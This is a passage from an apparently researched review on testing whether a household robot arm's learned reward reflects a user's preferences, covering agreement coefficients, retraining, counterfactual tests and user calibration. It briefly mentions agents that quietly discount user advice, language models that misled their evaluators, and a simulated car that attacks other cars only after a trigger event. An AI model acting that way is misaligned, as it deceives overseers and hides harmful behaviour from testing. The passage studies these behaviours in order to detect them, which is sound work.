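Neither study included lay users, and both used a stand-in for the expert. In Hungry Thirsty, the ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes. For the lander, one of the researchers judged 148 pairs of clips. A household user would supply the ranking in the expert's place, which is more realistic than asking them to tune weights. How well the coefficient works with such a person's ranking is still unknown.

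Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, so *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* also trains rewards directly to maximise a smooth version of it. Weights learned this way from the 148 comparisons led to landings in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for the usual loss, but the difference was not significant. A reward trained this way needs to be tested on the held-back trips, because a high coefficient on the training comparisons shows only that the training worked.

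### Good agreement and a bad policy

A reward can rank every held-back trip correctly and still train a terrible policy. Suppose the user has judged the first four trips in this table and would deduct 50 points for spilling the coffee. Nobody has recorded the fifth trip.

| Trip | User's total | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | −14 | −14 | −14 |
| Over the laptop | −18 | −17 | −22 |
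| Slow detour | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Close past the person | −34 | −30 | −33 |
| Fast swing that spills the coffee | −56 | −6 | −50 |

Reward A ranks all six pairs of the four judged trips as the user does, so its coefficient is 1. Reward B reverses the laptop route and the slow detour, so its coefficient is 0.67. But an arm trained on A learns the fast swing, the worst trip, while an arm trained on B learns the wide detour, the user's favourite. If the user had also judged the swing, A's coefficient would have been (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2 and B's (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. The test covers only recorded behaviour, whereas training maximises total reward over any behaviour the arm can produce.

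In the lunar lander study, one participant's reward had a coefficient of 0.68 and its agent never landed on the pad, while another's had a lower coefficient, 0.62, and its agent landed every time. Tien and colleagues report a more extreme example, in which robots failed even though their reward models were accurate.

*Event2Reward* (2026) reports a similar gap for a robot reward model. The model ranked successful trajectories above failed ones in about 96% of held-out pairs. Policies trained with this version averaged only 19.4% on a measure of performance over the course of training, compared with 36.7% for a version trained on a different kind of comparison. The test examined the part of the model that ranks whole trajectories, but a separate part supplies the reward at each step. The model was also less accurate when the successful trajectory came first (92.6%) than when it came second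 (99.3%), so a tester should present every pair in both orders.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship more systematically with language models. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the preferences for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies. They compared each copy's accuracy with how well a policy trained on it scored on the true reward. The rank correlation was 0.61 when they trained the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and 0.75 when they picked the best of several answers, which optimizes the reward less strongly. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could still differ considerably in performance.

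Other results support accuracy more. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how much people liked the resulting language model. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies in four simulated control tasks, where preferences were generated from a known reward. Accuracy therefore seems useful for comparing methods on average, but much less reliable for judging a single reward. A user's tester can reject a reward for low agreement, but high agreement alone isn't enough to accept one.

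Wen, Lou and colleagues found that, for policies trained with PPO, accuracy was more informative when the test pairs compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because training pushes the policy towards highly rated behaviour. For the arm, this means including close decisions between two decent trips as well as easy ones between a decent trip and a spill.

It is less clear whether the test trips should come from the agent that will learn from the reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can be misleading if the test examples differ substantially from what the policy produces. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models whose starting model or training prompts differed from the policy's scored well but lagged when used for PPO training. But Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from taking the test answers from the model being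 trained.

### Training a second agent

Training a policy on a reward is the only way to find out what the reward encourages, and that policy should start from scratch. An agent that learned alongside the reward model can behave well even if a new agent couldn't learn the same behaviour from the finished reward.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a simulated running robot. The researchers varied how much the original agent practiced between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on the finished reward ran worse. The researchers suspect that a skilled agent provides mostly examples of good running to compare, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad running to good.

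In a second test, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The original agent rarely visited the other room, and the reward model sometimes wrongly gave parts of it high values. Some new agents then went there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures. All the comparisons in both tests came from a known reward, and the tasks were simple, so averaging may not work on a larger scale.

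For a household, this test matters most when the reward stays in use after the agent changes, for example when somebody replaces the arm or updates its learning algorithm. A user who has been happy with the old arm has little evidence about the new one.

### Changing one consideration at a time

Even if the new policy carries the cup around the laptop, as the user wanted, it may do so for the wrong reason. Ordinary trips may never reveal this causal confusion, so the tester changes one thing, such as the position of the laptop or the apple, and keeps the rest of the scene the same.

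A series of such changes can also show how much a consideration counts. Suppose that a box on the table makes the detour longer by one step at a time, while the route over the laptop still takes 10 steps and intrudes 80 centimetres in total. With the user's penalty of 0.1 points per centimetre, the laptop route costs 18 points. The arm should therefore take the detour when it needs up to 17 steps and cross the laptop when it needs 19 or more. In general,

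penalty per centimetre ≈ (detour length at which the arm switches − 10) / 80.

An arm that takes an 11-step detour but crosses the laptop to avoid a 12-step one has a penalty between 0.0125 and 0.025, which is far too low for this user. The user can answer the same questions without seeing a number, by saying how long the detour would have to be before they would rather have the arm cross. If the user and the arm switch at very different lengths, the arm has learned what matters to the user but not how much it matters.

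Testing one change at a time has two limits. Moving the laptop may also bring it closer to the person, which changes two things at once. Some preferences also show up only in combination, such as tolerating a tilted cup anywhere except over the laptop. Four considerations require testing four single changes and six pairs, which is still manageable in a simulator.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a distinction from earlier work between two kinds of "what if" question. The first is what the agent would have done if a feature of the situation had been different, and the second is what it would have done with a different goal. Both help diagnose a bad trip. If moving the laptop doesn't change the arm's behavior but increasing the laptop penalty does, the arm can detect the laptop but gives it too little weight. If neither changes its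 behavior, the arm may have no working feature for the laptop.

Users don't have to construct these cases themselves. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), they ask "what if?" or "why not?" in ordinary words, and a language model turns the question into a changed scenario or a program for an alternative policy, which the system then simulates. The model has to guess numbers for phrases that contain none. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) starts from the action the user wanted and generates an earlier situation in which the agent would have taken it. For the arm, this might be the same table with the laptop a little further to the left. In a study, these examples made participants significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused a failure.

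According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied such methods only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. A kitchen is much more complex. A tester also has to think of the right change to make. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) includes a simulated car that drives normally until a particular event occurs, then tries to hit other cars, so a tester who never produced that event would see only normal driving.

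### Seeing whether the advice was used

A more direct approach is to show the user what the agent has learned. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, consider an agent that has its own task reward and also takes advice:

shaped reward = task reward + z × advice reward

The agent learns the multiplier z for each situation, so it can ignore advice that hinders the task. A user who sees the task succeed may wrongly believe that the agent followed their advice.

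To check whether the policy matches the user, the system runs a knockout tournament. It shows the user pictures of situations in pairs, and the winners meet in further rounds until one is left. The results form a *preference tree*, with the overall winner at the top. The system then repeats the tournament with the same first pairings, but uses the agent's shaped reward to decide the winners. Suppose there are two opening matches, each between an upright posture and a bent one. If the user picks the upright posture both times and the shaped reward favors the bent one both times, the user's tree will have an upright posture at the top and the agent's will have a bent one.

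In the experiment, a simulated humanoid had to walk, and a person advised it to stand straight. The humanoid walked almost as well as possible, so its performance did not reveal a problem, but the agent's tree showed that its reward favoured bent postures. When the advice matched the task reward exactly, the two trees were the same.

Verma and colleagues showed the two trees from the conflicting case to 20 participants. All recognised that the trees represented different preferences. After reading that the first tree favoured a straight posture, 85% agreed that the second favoured a bent one. The question included the answer, so this is weaker evidence than if participants had described the difference themselves.

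The agent's tree also comes from its reward rather than its behaviour. The tree can show that training discounted the advice, but a policy may fail to learn what its reward favours, so the user would still have to watch the humanoid walk to check how it behaves.

In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train readable policies and use the user's preferences to guide the training. They describe each policy by a list of attributes, which may include how intuitive it is or how easily a person could intervene. The method alternates between updating its estimate of the user's preferences, based on which of two policies the user prefers, and using that estimate to improve the policies with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies existing policies and keeps promising ones. It leaves out any policy that is worse than another in every respect, since the user's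 rejection of it would reveal little about their preferences.

The experiments in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* use decision trees, which choose an action by a sequence of simple tests. In two small environments, the method produced trees that matched the preferences substantially better than two existing methods, with fewer questions. However, all the preferences were artificial, so the results don't show whether a non-expert could read the trees or choose well between them.

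Readable policies could help with the problem of the laptop that always stood on the left. One decision tree might test whether the laptop is within 30 centimetres of the path, and another whether the cup is on the right half of the table. A user who reads both can tell at once which test reflects the right reason. A policy that works from camera images would be much harder to reduce to such tests.

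### Prediction and confidence

Asking users to predict the agent's next move tests whether they understand it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this format with 29 participants, who predict a move first without an explanation and then with one. Understanding and alignment are different, though, since a user may correctly predict that the arm will cross the laptop. So the tester should ask what the arm will do and also what it ought to do:

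| User expects | User wants | Arm takes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Detour | Detour | The user understands the arm, and it does what they want |
| Laptop route | Detour | Laptop route | The user knows about the fault |
| Detour | Detour | Laptop route | The user has missed a fault |
| Laptop route | Detour | Detour | The arm is better than the user thinks |

The third row is the most dangerous, because the user would leave such an arm unsupervised. A few correct predictions prove little, since someone guessing between two routes would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time.

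There is little evidence that users' confidence in an agent tracks its actual alignment, and most of it is indirect, so asking users how confident they are is a simpler but unproven test. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analysed an existing set of 816 statements by people about how reinforcement learning agents learn. Observers tended to equate visible success with learning, and often mistook an agent's exploration for randomness or a failure to learn. Such observers would probably think an arm that tries several routes was failing, even if its reward model were correct, and would trust one that avoids the laptop only by always keeping to the right.

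In Yuan and colleagues' scouting game, explanations improved alignment but did not significantly increase trust. Trust can also rise without better alignment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* found that explanations increased users' trust and satisfaction, although explaining a policy does not change it. The cases in which trained language models misled their evaluators are another warning against treating trust as evidence of alignment.

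More encouragingly, participants in the lunar lander study who saw the coefficient, a measure of agreement that most users lack, felt more successful than the others, and their agents did land more often. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) selected situations in which a robot's behaviour should reveal its objective. The more helpful situations participants saw, the higher their confidence scores, with a correlation of 0.83. But the selected situations did not do significantly better than random ones.

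The agent can also show what it has understood while the user is still teaching it. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), 87 people taught an agent which objects belong in which bins, with and without feedback on what it had learned. The study measured how they taught and how confident they said they were in the agent's understanding, and reports that feedback helped.

To check whether a user's confidence is justified, the tester can ask how sure they are of each prediction. If a user is 90% sure of each of 20 predictions and gets 13 right (65%), they are overconfident by 25 percentage points. That user should see more altered situations before leaving the arm unsupervised near the laptop.

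### Asking again later

All of these tests compare the agent with what the user said at one time, and both studies of the coefficient collected the expert's preferences only once. Muslimani and colleagues point out that the coefficient can mislead if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Having the user judge some of the same trips again after a few weeks is a simple check.

Suppose the user compares 20 pairs of trips again, without seeing their earlier answers, and reverses three answers. The coefficient between their old and new answers is (17 − 3) / 20 = 0.7. A reward that scores 0.7 against the old answers therefore matches them as well as the user's new answers do, and pushing the score much higher might only train the arm to repeat the user's mistakes.

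The tester should also look at which answers changed. Three unrelated reversals are probably mistakes or close calls. If all three involve passing close to a guest, the user may have changed their mind about that, perhaps after living with the arm for a while. The tester can find out in a short conversation with the user. If the user's view has changed, the arm should learn from the new answers, even though it passed the original test.
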